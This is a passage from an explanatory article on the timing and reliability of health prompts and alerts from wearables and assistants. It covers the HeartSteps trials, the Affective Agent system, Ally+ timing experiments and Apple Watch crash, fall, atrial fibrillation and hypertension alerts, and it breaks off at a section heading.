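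Some earlier researchers built their models after the study had ended, but a live assistant has to decide in the moment, as Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*. It cannot use data from later in the day to learn that a rise in heart rate was the start of a run.

### What a raised heart rate means

The main difficulty with physiological signals is that many causes produce the same reading. Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi (2026), in *Affective Agent*, observe that an elevated heart rate alone is not enough to tell whether the wearer is exercising, worried about a deadline or drinking coffee. Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, add laughing with friends as another possible cause.

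To see how far extra information can help, suppose a watch registers 100 episodes of raised heart rate over a few weeks, 10 of them caused by stress. The watch can use step counts to set aside most of the episodes caused by exercise. If the wearer logs most cups of coffee, it can set aside the episodes caused by those cups too. After some weeks it may also learn that this wearer's heart rate always rises on Thursdays, during a weekly card game.

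| Cause | All episodes | After step counts | After coffee tags | After personal history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coffee | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Laughter or excitement | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Stress | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Share due to stress** | **10%** | **18%** | **26%** | **38%** |

Each step helps, but the watch would still be wrong more often than right. Using step counts also makes the watch miss one real case, in which the wearer was hurrying to a meeting they dreaded. In some of the 9 remaining episodes of stress, the wearer is in the middle of the meeting that is causing it and could not use a breathing exercise.

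Brown, Moon and colleagues tested the value of tags with seven students, who wore a Garmin wristband for two to four weeks and logged 269 activities and events. The students could see their tags laid over their heart data. One student noticed that their stress before meetings was higher than the meetings warranted and fell once a meeting started. They decided to try positive self-talk beforehand. Tagging and syncing took 5 to 10 minutes a day, and some students logged events well after they happened, which would be too late for an assistant deciding whether to interrupt during the event.

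Even with a correct tag, the body measurements gave conflicting signs of relaxation and strain. After prayer, journaling or meditation, the students' average heart rate fell, which suggests relaxation. Their heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, also fell, which usually suggests strain. Garmin's stress score dropped by 2 points in the first 15 minutes but was slightly above its starting level after two hours. Brown and colleagues think the concentration these activities demand may explain the conflict. With seven students and many comparisons, chance could also explain some of it. An assistant that used only one of the three measures could reach the opposite conclusion from one that used another.

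A companion paper on the same students, *Personalized and Context-Aware Transformer Models for Predicting Post-Intervention Physiological Responses* (Brown, Dean and Doshi-Velez, 2026), adds personal history. Its model used the previous 90 minutes of body signals, step counts, the time of day and the type of activity the student had just finished to predict whether heart measures would rise or fall over the next two hours. It made no prediction when the expected effect was too small or too uncertain. The interval between heartbeats was the most predictable measure, mainly within the first hour. Such a model might help an assistant choose between suggesting a walk and suggesting a rest, but it does not predict whether the student would welcome the suggestion.

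### Affective Agent

Affective Agent addresses that last decision, whether a stress reading warrants any response. Its example is a software engineer whose wristband registers rising stress during an afternoon of coding. A simple rule would send a breathing reminder and break her concentration. Affective Agent can instead wait, do nothing, or adjust the room's lighting, temperature or sound, which demands no attention from her.

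The system has three layers:

- **Perception** summarizes the body signals every five minutes and grades their quality. Three small classifiers estimate stress, mental load and thermal comfort, and the system treats their outputs as evidence that may be wrong.
- **Personalization** stores the five most recent interventions and their apparent effects, along with slower-changing patterns, such as a lower resting heart rate in the mornings. New users start with general defaults. The system treats a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity.
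- **Reasoning** uses a language model with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run without a cloud service. A first pass weighs the signals, the context and the history. A second pass checks the provisional decision against them and can revise it.

Ordinary software then checks the chosen action against safety limits before anything in the room changes. The body data never leaves the device. Learning slowly keeps the system from drawing hasty conclusions about users, but users should also have a setting, so that someone who hates warm light can say so on the first day.

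Mun and colleagues tested two versions on 1,600 simulated decisions about whether to intervene, wait or abstain. The versions chose correctly 78.2% and 81.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a set of fixed rules. Removing the memory from the first version lowered its accuracy to 73.1% and its success at picking the right kind of adjustment from 86.4% to 60.5%. Personal history therefore helped more with choosing what to do than with deciding whether to act. Removing the second pass lowered the accuracy to 71.5%.

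A simulator produced all the users, their body signals and the correct answers, and the models had trained on scenarios from the same simulator. Some of their 30-point lead over the fixed rules therefore reflects how well they learned the simulator's logic. Mun and colleagues note that the simulator leaves out competing tasks, social demands and users who reject help because of their mood. These factors are a large part of what makes a real person unavailable.

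The models' inaccurate confidence estimates and slow decisions would also cause trouble in a product. Their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by about 26 and 30 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the fixed rules. A cost-benefit threshold of 0.4 means very little if the probability can be off by 0.3. The system abstains when its confidence is low, but that safeguard depends on the confidence figure being accurate. Each decision took 54 or 83 seconds on a small computer board. That is acceptable for room lighting, though the engineer may have left the room by then, and Mun and colleagues recommend checking the context again before acting.

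### Is self-reported availability a sound ground truth?

Most of these accuracy figures measure agreement with what people said about themselves, so they are only as good as those answers.

Asking people whether they can be interrupted is itself an interruption, and the busiest people are the least likely to reply. The four administrators left 54 of the 672 prompts unanswered, mostly because they were on the phone or with a visitor, and the researchers counted these as ratings of 5. That could have exaggerated the link between talking and being unavailable, but Hudson and colleagues found that removing the 54 cases barely changed the results. The gap in the later study of ten employees is harder to correct. If someone did not answer and was not on the phone, the team discarded the prompt because they could not tell an absorbed person from an empty office. One intern found the prompts so annoying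 that she had the sensors removed early, so the study has less data from the kind of person who most needs a well-timed assistant.

People also use the scale differently. One researcher in that study chose "highly interruptible" for 67 of 105 ratings, and another never chose it in 68 ratings. Their jobs may have differed that much, or a 3 from one may have meant the same as a 1 from the other. A single model for both has to treat their ratings as comparable, which is one reason to let each user adjust the threshold.

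A deeper problem is that people can't answer "How interruptible are you?" without knowing what the interruption is. Participants in Ho and Intille's pilot tests struggled with the question for this reason, so the final version asked about a phone call or a reminder, though no actual call or reminder followed. Someone who rates themselves a 5 would still want to be told about a fire in the kitchen. The Carnegie Mellon team deliberately left content out, expecting each message's importance to be estimated separately.

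Measuring behavior avoids the rating scale, but behavior also depends on what the interruption contains. The programmers' delays were comparable because every interruption was the same kind of arithmetic problem, whereas real notifications vary. In *AttenTrack*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent phone users a short survey ten seconds after a notification arrived, asking how focused they were and why they had responded as they did. The user's own state accounted for about 55% of the reactions. When people were not very focused, their responses depended more on the notification itself, and messages from other people or with novel content attracted them. An assistant that took every quick tap as proof of availability would therefore partly be measuring how appealing its messages were.

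Lin and colleagues therefore used self-rated focus as their ground truth. Their model needs only non-sensitive phone data, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80% when they set it up for timing interruptions. But focus differs from availability, since a person can be idle and still not want company.

Ho and Intille add that a welcome interruption may still harm a person's work. The reverse can also happen, as participants in a study by Mark and colleagues finished interrupted work sooner but felt more stressed. Self-reports are reasonable evidence of how an interruption would feel, which is a large part of C, the harm of an unwanted prompt in Horvitz's rule. They contain almost no information about B, the benefit of a wanted one. A model trained on them can help an assistant avoid bad moments, but it can't be used to judge whether a prompt is worth sending.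 To find that out, researchers have to send real prompts and measure what people do next, as the HeartSteps team did with suggestions to walk.

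## HeartSteps: measuring whether a prompt helps at that moment

HeartSteps is a phone app that uses data from an activity-tracking wristband to suggest short walks to people who spend most of the day sitting. Its designers wanted to know whether a suggestion sent at a particular moment makes someone walk more than they otherwise would. To find out, they randomly chose, several times a day, whether to send each person a suggestion.

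### The parts of a just-in-time intervention

HeartSteps is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a program that uses information about a person's current state to decide when to support a change in behavior and what support to give. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues published a widely used framework for such programs in 2018. Mishra and colleagues list its six elements, which look like this in HeartSteps:

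| Element | Meaning | In HeartSteps |
|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | The long-term goal | Lasting physical activity |
| Proximal outcome | A short-term result that should lead to it | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
| Decision points | When the program chooses | Five times a day |
| Intervention options | What it can do, including nothing | Suggest a walk, suggest a stretch, stay silent |
| Tailoring variables | The information it uses to choose | For example, whether the person may be driving |
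| Decision rules | How that information determines the choice | "If the person may be driving, stay silent" |

Qian, Walton and colleagues recount in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that the team first planned a decision point for every waking minute. Earlier data on working people then showed that step counts vary most around the two commutes, at lunch, in mid-afternoon and after dinner, so people probably have the most room to walk more at those times. Each participant picked five exact times to suit their day.

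In this framework, a moment is right for support when the person is both vulnerable, meaning at heightened risk of whatever the program is trying to prevent, and receptive, meaning able to take in and use the support.

Good decision rules are hard to write because behavioral theories are rarely detailed enough to predict when a given prompt will work. Klasnja and colleagues pointed this out in 2015 and proposed the micro-randomized trial as a way to test when a prompt works.

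### Randomizing every decision

An ordinary randomized trial randomly assigns each person once, either to the app or to no app. This measures the effect of the app as a whole, but doesn't show which prompts helped. A micro-randomized trial randomizes again at every decision point, often hundreds of times per person, to determine whether the app sends a prompt. Researchers can then compare what happens after the same person gets a prompt with what happens when they don't, across many different circumstances.

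An invented example shows why chance has to make the choice. Suppose someone usually takes 600 steps in the half hour after noon and 100 in a half hour after dinner, and a prompt adds 50 steps at either time. Over ten days there are ten lunchtimes and ten evenings. The app could favor lunchtimes, or it could prompt at random with a 60% chance each time:

| | Lunchtimes with a prompt | Evenings with a prompt | Average steps after a prompt | Average steps after silence | Apparent effect |
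|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **App favors lunchtimes** | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 550 | 200 | 350 |
| **Chance decides** | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 400 | 350 | 50 |

In the first row, the prompt looks seven times as effective as it is, because the app sent most of its prompts when the person was going to walk anyway. In the second row, lunchtimes make up half of each group, so they don't bias the comparison. Randomization also balances influences that nobody recorded, such as mood or a sore knee. In a real trial the balance is only approximate, so researchers need many decision points. They also reduce noise by adjusting for factors such as steps taken in the previous half hour. But they usually need far fewer participants than they would to compare separate groups of people.

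The estimate applies only to moments when the app could either send a prompt or not. If the app never prompts people while they are driving, the trial provides no information about prompting them then. The estimate also depends on how many prompts people are used to. Qian and colleagues contrast a schedule of one prompt every other day with one of four a day. On the busier schedule, people may be so tired of the app that one more prompt has almost no effect, even if the same prompt would have worked well on the lighter schedule.

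### Six weeks of suggestions

The first HeartSteps trial enrolled 44 adults for six weeks, giving each up to 210 decision points. At each one, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes and a 30% chance of sending an "anti-sedentary" suggestion, such as stretching the arms. Otherwise it sent nothing. The app matched the wording of each suggestion to the person's location, the weather, the time of day and the day of the week.

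These odds produce about three suggestions a day. The team considered two a day about right, but in pilot testing people missed roughly one a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the rate. A prompt on the wrist would probably have reached more people but also irritated more of them.

The app always stayed silent in three situations:

- **Possible driving.** The phone's sensors could not distinguish a driver from a passenger, so people on a bus got no suggestions either.
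- **Recent activity.** The person was already walking or running, or had stopped within the past 90 seconds.
- **A snooze.** Users could turn suggestions off for one, two, four or eight hours.

On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people would otherwise have taken in the next half hour, an increase of 14%. The uncertainty range is from a decrease of about 1% to an increase of 31%, so the result falls just short of statistical significance. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, or 24%, a statistically significant increase.

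Anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect on step count, perhaps partly because someone can stretch their arms at a desk without taking a step. The result is good evidence that these suggestions don't lead to walking, but it doesn't show whether people followed them.

Thirty-five steps is about twenty seconds of walking. The average includes suggestions that people ignored or never saw, so it could come from a few real walks. If a five-minute walk is 500 steps, one extra walk for every fourteen suggestions would produce this average. At three suggestions a day, that is one extra walk about every five days. By Horvitz's rule, the suggestions are worth sending only if the benefit of one extra walk outweighs the harm of thirteen interruptions that changed nothing.

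The effect also declined steeply during the trial, which the average does not show. At the start, a suggestion of either kind raised the step count by 66%, or 167 steps, and a walking suggestion more than doubled it. Using data from 37 of the participants, Qian and colleagues estimate that the increase from either kind had fallen to 16% by the middle of the trial. Their fitted line reaches zero after about four weeks, though the exact date means little because a straight line is a crude description of how people lose interest. Still, an effect that fades this quickly is a serious problem for a device that people are supposed to wear for years.

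Habituation or burden could cause such a decline. Habituation means that people respond less and less to a repeated signal and may eventually stop noticing it. Burden means that the interruptions irritate people so much that they disengage. More varied messages might help with habituation, but they would do little for someone who is sick of being interrupted. Fewer prompts could help with both.

In the trial, walking suggestions also had a larger effect when people were at home or at work than when they were elsewhere. The difference was barely statistically significant and was one of several the researchers examined, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial than as a rule about where to prompt.

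### How the second version learned to hold back

The second version of HeartSteps replaced the fixed 60% chance with reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices based on their measured results. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the algorithm, which still decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. It compares the steps a suggestion is likely to add now with the steps that may be lost later if it makes future suggestions less effective.

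To estimate a prompt's later negative effects, the algorithm keeps a running total of recent prompts, called the dosage. Each prompt adds one to the total, which shrinks to 95% of its value from one decision point to the next. A prompt's contribution therefore halves in a little under three days. Someone prompted at every decision point would approach a dosage of 20, and someone prompted at a fifth of them would average about 4.

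The algorithm then sends a suggestion with a probability that reflects how confident it is that the immediate gain exceeds the later cost. Say it expects a gain of 30 steps, with a standard deviation of 20 to reflect its uncertainty:

| Expected later cost | Chance that the gain is larger | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 69% | 69% |
| 40 steps | 31% | 31% |
| 60 steps | 7% | 10% |

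The last row differs because the algorithm always keeps the probability between 10% and 80%. These limits keep it collecting examples of both prompts and silence, which it needs to detect changes in a person's response. The lower limit also means that someone who gets no benefit from the suggestions will still receive one every two days on average, a small nuisance they bear so that the algorithm can keep learning.

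Dosage is only a rough measure of burden. The algorithm measures the downside of another prompt in lost steps, so annoyance affects its decisions only if it makes the person walk less. It would treat a user who resents every suggestion but gets up each time as a good candidate for more prompts.

In a pilot with eight people, the algorithm was too slow to reduce suggestions when they stopped working. It gets at most five results a day, and each is a step count that depends mostly on other things, such as meetings and errands. An annoyed user may delete the app before the pattern becomes clear. A "fewer suggestions" button could give the algorithm the same information in one tap.

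*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) discusses the same constraint. HeartSteps can't experiment freely on its users, because too many prompts can burden them and lead them to disengage. The users, devices and messages have also changed across its four deployments, so lessons from one deployment may not hold in the next.

### Prompting when a reply is likely

Another approach is to predict receptivity and wait for a good moment. Mishra and colleagues tested this with Ally+, an iPhone app in which a chatbot coach sets daily step goals. Eighty-three people installed the app for a three-week study. The coach opened each conversation with a greeting such as "Good morning" and gave advice only if the person replied. The researchers counted someone as receptive if they replied within ten minutes.

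For each greeting, the app randomly picked one of three timing methods. The first sent the greeting at a random time. The second used a static model trained on data from 141 iPhone users in an earlier study. Its inputs were the time of day, the type of day, physical activity, battery, Wi-Fi and whether the phone was unlocked. The third used an adaptive model that averaged a general prediction with one learned from the individual user.

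| Timing | Replied within 10 minutes | Replied at all |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Static model | 39.2% | 73.6% |
| Adaptive model | 32.8% | 73.3% |

The static model raised quick replies by 38%, even though it had predicted fairly weakly on the earlier data, with an F1 score of 0.36 against 0.25 for random guessing. The adaptive model's gain in quick replies was not statistically significant. A software bug had stopped it from running for the first weeks of the study, so it timed only 241 greetings. The share of its greetings that got quick replies rose by almost one percentage point a day, but that trend could also be due to chance.

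Good timing may also slow habituation. Over the three weeks, quick replies fell significantly when greetings were timed randomly, but did not fall significantly when the static model timed them.

The comparison probably overstates the models' benefit somewhat. If a model found no suitable moment within half an hour, the app sent the greeting anyway and recorded it as randomly timed. Mishra and colleagues argue that half an hour after a random time is still a random time, but these greetings went out only after the model had found the whole half hour unsuitable. If its predictions were any good, they arrived at worse moments than usual and lowered the results for random timing.

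Replying to "Good morning" is also very different from going for a walk. Someone lying on a sofa with an unlocked phone may answer at once and stay where they are. The greeting's lack of content makes this a clean test of timing. But the results cover replies, not steps, so they don't establish that better timing made anyone more active.

Mishra and colleagues cite two other attempts, which had mixed results. In a study of over 680,000 phone users by Okoshi and colleagues, people responded up to 49% faster to notifications that arrived at breaks between activities. But users of a stress-management app tested by Morrison and colleagues responded no differently to notifications sent at model-chosen times than to those sent at random times. Mishra and colleagues suspect that Morrison's models had too little data on each person and relied on clues that work better for ordinary notifications.

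### Does adapting the prompts help?

Researchers have since tested many more of these programs. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a September 2026 systematic review, covers 37 studies with 6,939 participants. The more favorable randomized trials found increases in daily steps and in weekly moderate or vigorous exercise, but the size of the effect varied widely. Fewer than one in four randomized trials reported step data complete enough to combine, and most of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, an August 2026 review of programs for people with chronic diseases, found only a few small trials with short follow-up.

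Showing that an assistant works better than no treatment isn't enough to justify continually monitoring its user. If a reminder at a fixed time works just as well, the sensing is an unnecessary intrusion. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (2025) found nine papers on five just-in-time programs. The programs reduced symptoms more than no treatment did, but not significantly more than interventions that weren't just-in-time. With so few studies, a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

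The evidence for health behaviors in general is more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found moderate to large advantages over both waiting lists and other treatments, though it calls the evidence on physical activity mixed. So the evidence reasonably supports prompting people to walk, but gives much less support to the claim that the prompts work because they are adapted to the moment.

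Language models can vary the wording of messages, which could help if people stop responding because the suggestions have started to look alike. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a system in which a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning, chooses which type of message to send, and a language model writes it for the individual. Because the two steps are separate, the choice of message type can be inspected. The study collected ratings of the messages and measures of motivation, but a message can score well on both without making anyone more active.

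A language model can also help with timing. In *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems*, Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025) extend the just-in-time idea to wearables with cameras and microphones. They argue that a prompt risks being a false alarm if it comes too early and has little effect on what the wearer does next if it comes too late. Their prototype, Mirai, speaks in a clone of the wearer's voice, for example as the wearer reaches for a chocolate bar.

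Mirai's filter triggers a response when a classifier's output changes to "yes", and again at every third time step while it stays there, rather than at fixed decision points. A language model then decides whether to speak, with instructions to wait until the wearer has been quiet for a while and nobody else is visibly talking. The filter has nothing like HeartSteps' dosage, so a string of ignored nudges doesn't make it trigger less often. Fang and colleagues believe that such nudges work partly because they are unexpected. If so, habituation will be hard to avoid, because frequent nudges soon stop being a surprise. They illustrate the idea with prototypes and leave the measurement of good timing to future work.

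### What half an hour of steps leaves out

The HeartSteps team chose a 30-minute window as a compromise. A window of 5 or even 15 minutes might have closed before people could act, and an hour would have included too much unrelated walking. But someone who walks at three o'clock may skip their usual stroll after dinner. Qian and colleagues warn that such compensation can cancel out the benefit. In that case, the 30-minute count would record a success even though the person walked no more than usual that day.

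Annoyance that builds up over weeks is harder to detect because it affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose three prompts a day leave someone so fed up that they take 20 fewer steps in every half hour, whether or not they were just prompted. The difference between the two cases, which the trial uses to measure a prompt's effect, stays the same even though the prompts together have made the person less active.

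To detect this, researchers have to assign people to different schedules for the whole study. The team behind BariFit, a program for people who have had weight-loss surgery, did this with daily step goals. For 120 days, some participants received a goal every morning and others had about one day off a week, so the team could compare their average daily steps. BariFit also sent separate activity suggestions, but fewer than HeartSteps did, at about 1.5 a day, because the team expected people to tolerate no more.

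Dropout can also make a prompt's average benefit look larger than it is. If 100 people start a trial and 40 have taken off the wristband by the fifth week, a prompt that adds 50 steps for each of the remaining 60 will appear to add 50 steps, but the average across everyone who started is 30. Later analyses can narrow the group further. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reuses data from the first HeartSteps trial but drops 10 of the 37 people because they never interacted with the app. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* examines ten participants from a separate year-long HeartSteps study, selected partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. Both choices suit the models, but the results provide little evidence about people who gave up.

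The snooze function could reveal some of this annoyance early. If someone first turns suggestions off for an hour and later does so for eight hours every morning, that is a clear sign. But the main estimate leaves out snoozed moments because no prompt was possible then, so people influence the measured effect less as they snooze more. Researchers could count snoozes, deleted apps and days without the wristband as separate outcomes.

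Later work on HeartSteps pays more attention to how people feel. The clinical trial site Decentrialz lists a three-month pilot recruiting 60 cardiac rehabilitation patients, in which some prompts are meant to improve people's feelings about physical activity. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* names those feelings and engagement with the app, alongside step counts, as possible goals for the learning algorithm. An algorithm with those goals could learn to stop prompting someone who still walks when prompted but has begun to hate the prompts.

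## Apple Watch alerts for falls, crashes and heart conditions

An Apple Watch can call an ambulance unnecessarily or warn a healthy person that they may have high blood pressure. These errors are more serious than a badly timed suggestion from HeartSteps, which might briefly irritate someone. About 30 million people in the United States and 200 million worldwide use an Apple Watch, according to the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026), so even rare errors affect many people.

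### From a hard fall to an emergency call

Apple describes how Fall Detection works:

1. After a hard fall, the watch taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert. The wearer can call for help or tap "I'm OK".
2. If the watch detects that the wearer is moving, it waits for an answer and does not call anyone automatically.
3. If it detects no movement for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown. The alarm gets louder so that someone nearby may hear it, and the wearer can still cancel.
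4. When the countdown ends, the watch calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with the wearer's coordinates. It also messages the wearer's emergency contacts.

Crash Detection, which runs on recent watches and on the iPhone 14 and later, calls emergency services sooner. The device sounds an alarm for 10 seconds, counts down from 30 with louder noises and stronger vibrations, and then calls. Apple's description doesn't mention a check for movement, so a driver who walked away from a wreck without noticing the alarm would apparently still trigger a call.

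When a user ignored Lumière's help window, the software treated that as a refusal. After a crash, a watch has to treat no response as a sign that something may be wrong, because an unconscious person can't answer. This inference makes sense only if a conscious person would have noticed the alarm.

People usually notice an alarm on the wrist. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, a pilot study from January 2026, tested alarms for smartwatches that detect cardiac arrest. People could cancel almost all of them within 10 to 20 seconds, and they responded faster to alarms that included vibration than to sound alone. Wearers need a chance to cancel because false alarms add up. One detector has a specificity of 99.9% per minute, so it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 minutes without a cardiac arrest. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so each wearer would get about 526 false alarms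 a year.

### Skiers and the emergency dispatchers

Apple launched Crash Detection in September 2022. Within weeks, iPhones on a roller coaster at an Ohio amusement park had made 12 emergency calls, according to *WCPO* (2022). The figures below, from the ski season that followed, come from Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* and Fox Business's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

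| Dispatch center | Period | Automated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Summit County, Colorado | November 2022 | 111 |
| Summit County, Colorado | December 2022 | 338 |
| Summit County, Colorado | January 2023 | 524 |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | Each day, midwinter | 15 to 20 |
| Cook County, Minnesota | From December 1 to early 2023 | 155 |

Summit County's totals may include a few real emergencies. Cook County's sheriff described all 155 calls there as false, and none of Pitkin County's calls from the slopes had turned out to be an emergency.

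Skiers can trigger a call without falling. A rescuer quoted in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) said that a device can mistake a chairlift ride for a car journey and a sudden stop at the bottom of a run for a crash.

The way the alarm reached people made matters worse, because skiers who didn't know it was sounding couldn't cancel it. KUNC (2023) reported that watches with Fall Detection had caused only a trickle of calls from skiers in earlier years, and that the iPhone 14 caused the surge. Summit County's communications director told Fox Business that skiers had their phones in their ski pants and puffy coats and weren't picking them up.

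Cook County's sheriff estimated that its 155 calls took nearly 30 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each. At that rate, if one automated call in a thousand saved a life, each life saved would take roughly 200 hours of work. Most people would consider that worthwhile, but the calculation leaves out the real emergencies that have to wait. Cook County has one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after inmates. In Summit County, dispatchers called back, often got no answer, and sent the ski patrol to the coordinates. The center's interim director told Eastman that the volume of calls was "desensitizing us a little bit".

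Skiers had little reason to change anything. If 5,000 people with suitable devices skied in Pitkin County each day and triggered a total of 20 false calls, someone who skis ten days a year would trigger one about every 25 years. The dispatchers would get one every 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. Horvitz's rule counts only harm to the user, but here most of the harm falls on dispatchers and other people who need help, so an assistant that learned only from its wearer's reactions would never detect that harm. Summit County's interim director told The New York Times that "Apple needs to put in their own call center".

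Apple sent four representatives to observe her team. It also adjusted Crash Detection in three iPhone updates between November 2022 and March 2023, without giving details, according to iphonewalle's *iOS 16.4 Further Optimizes iPhone 14's Crash Detection After False 911 Calls* (2023). Apple has since tripled the final countdown, which was 10 seconds in an earlier version of its instructions. The dispatchers' figures all predate the longer countdown, so they don't measure its effect.

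Summit County's communications director also wanted devices to cancel the call if they detected continued movement, much as Fall Detection already doesn't call automatically when the wearer is moving. This would probably stop many of the calls from skiers. But it would also stop the automatic call for a badly injured driver who staggered out of a car and did not notice the alarm.

### How often the alerts save someone

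Apple said in early 2023 that Crash Detection had "already contributed to saving several lives" (iphonewalle, *Apple Responds to Yet Another Report About iPhone 14's Crash Detection Feature*, 2023). Rescue stories still appear regularly. Two from July 2026 are Miller's *Man credits Apple Watch with saving his life after collapsing at home* and Heisler's *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious*, which is about a mountain biker.

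Such cases show that the alerts can work when the wearer can't call for help, but not how often they work, since falls the watch misses rarely make the news. Apple warns only that the watch cannot detect all falls. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems*, a review from December 2025, cites a research system that detected over 99% of falls in controlled tests, with very few false alarms. But developers train many of these systems on falls that people act out in laboratories, and in daily life sitting down abruptly can set them off.

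### Irregular heartbeats and the Apple Heart Study

The watch also looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Its optical sensor checks the pulse from time to time while the wearer is still. In the Apple Heart Study, the software sent a notification only if at least five of six one-minute readings within 48 hours were irregular, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*. Requiring repeated irregular readings prevents many false alarms, but the watch can miss short episodes as a result.

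*Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* summarizes a study in which Stanford and Apple enrolled 419,297 people who had not reported having atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 people (0.52%) got a notification. The researchers offered them a video consultation and mailed them an electrocardiogram (ECG) patch, which records the heart's electrical activity, to wear for up to a week. Of the 450 people who returned usable recordings, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing the patch.

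The other 66% of notifications were not necessarily false alarms, because atrial fibrillation can come and go, and the patch arrived after the episode that had triggered the notification. When the watch sent another notification while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. This figure probably overstates the precision of a first notification, because people who got a second one during the week they wore the patch were likely to have frequent episodes.

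Stanford Medicine (2019) presented the 0.52% notification rate as easing concerns about too many alerts. The rate is reassuring about false alarms, because even if every notification had been wrong, only about one participant in 200 would have received one. It doesn't show how many cases the watch missed, because people without a notification never got a patch. The rate rose with age, to 3.2% among participants aged 65 and over.

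### What a blood-pressure alert means at 25 and at 65

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a feature that notifies wearers of possible hypertension, or chronic high blood pressure, without measuring their blood pressure. About every two hours, when the wearer is sitting still, the watch records a minute of data on how blood volume under the skin changes with each heartbeat (Apple, 2025). Software scores each recording for signs of hypertension, averages the scores over 30 days and sends a notification if the average passes a threshold.

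In Apple's validation study, 1,863 people without a previous hypertension diagnosis wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. The feature notified 241 of the 585 who turned out to have hypertension, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 41.2%. It detected 54% of the more severe cases and 30% of the milder ones. It sent no notification to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. Of the 99 who got a false alarm, 53 had elevated blood pressure just below the cutoff, so an early warning may have been useful to them.

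Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues applied these rates to US survey data in an analysis published in JAMA. Among people who do not know of any high blood pressure, about 14% of those under 30 and 45% of those aged 60 and over have it. For 1,000 wearers in each group, the results work out as follows:

| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, alert | 58 | 185 |
| Hypertension, no alert | 82 | 265 |
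| No hypertension, alert | 66 | 42 |
| No hypertension, no alert | 794 | 508 |
| **Chance of hypertension after an alert** | **47%** | **81%** |
| **Chance of hypertension without an alert** | **9%** | **34%** |

The published analysis gives 10% instead of 9% for younger people without an alert, presumably because it uses unrounded figures. For a 25-year-old, an alert means roughly even odds of having hypertension. For a 65-year-old, an alert means hypertension is likely, but the absence of one is not very informative, because one in three older wearers without an alert still has hypertension. That is more than twice the rate among all people under 30.

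The calculation assumes that the feature works equally well at all ages. In Apple's study, it had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so an alert is probably somewhat more reliable for the younger wearer than the table shows, and somewhat less reliable for the older one.

Someone who wears the watch for a year goes through about twelve 30-day evaluations, and each could produce a false alarm. If the errors were independent, 38% of people without hypertension would get at least one false alarm over six evaluations. In a two-year study summarized by the FDA (2025), only about 14% did, and most of them got it in the first month. The errors seem to recur in the same people, presumably because something about their pulse resembles hypertension.

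### Why an emergency call needs a lower threshold

By Horvitz's rule, if getting help to one unconscious person justifies 1,000 unnecessary calls, the watch should call whenever the probability of an emergency is above about 0.1%. The countdown makes this low threshold more tolerable because most people who are fine will cancel the call before anyone else has to respond.

Hypertension causes damage over years, and the software checks again every 30 days, so a late notification usually does much less harm than a late ambulance. A false alarm can worry a healthy person and lead to medical appointments. Apple chose a threshold that prioritizes avoiding false alarms over finding every case. Japan's medical regulator, PMDA, lists the validation study's performance goals as 90% specificity and only 30% sensitivity.

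The best threshold also depends on the wearer's age. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 80% and cut specificity to 70% (both figures are invented). Among 1,000 people under 30, the feature would find 54 more cases and cause 192 more false alarms, compared with 175 more cases and 123 more false alarms among 1,000 people aged 60 and over. The lower threshold might therefore be worth using for the older group even if it seems a poor choice for the younger one. The FDA has approved a plan that lets Apple change the notification rule and use demographic data in its model without a new application, provided that the revised version performs no worse than the original.

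Like the countdown, a blood-pressure cuff lets people easily rule out a false alarm. The hypertension notification encourages wearers to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days, according to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. Apple (2025) recommends sharing the results with a doctor at the next visit.

### Worry, extra visits and false reassurance

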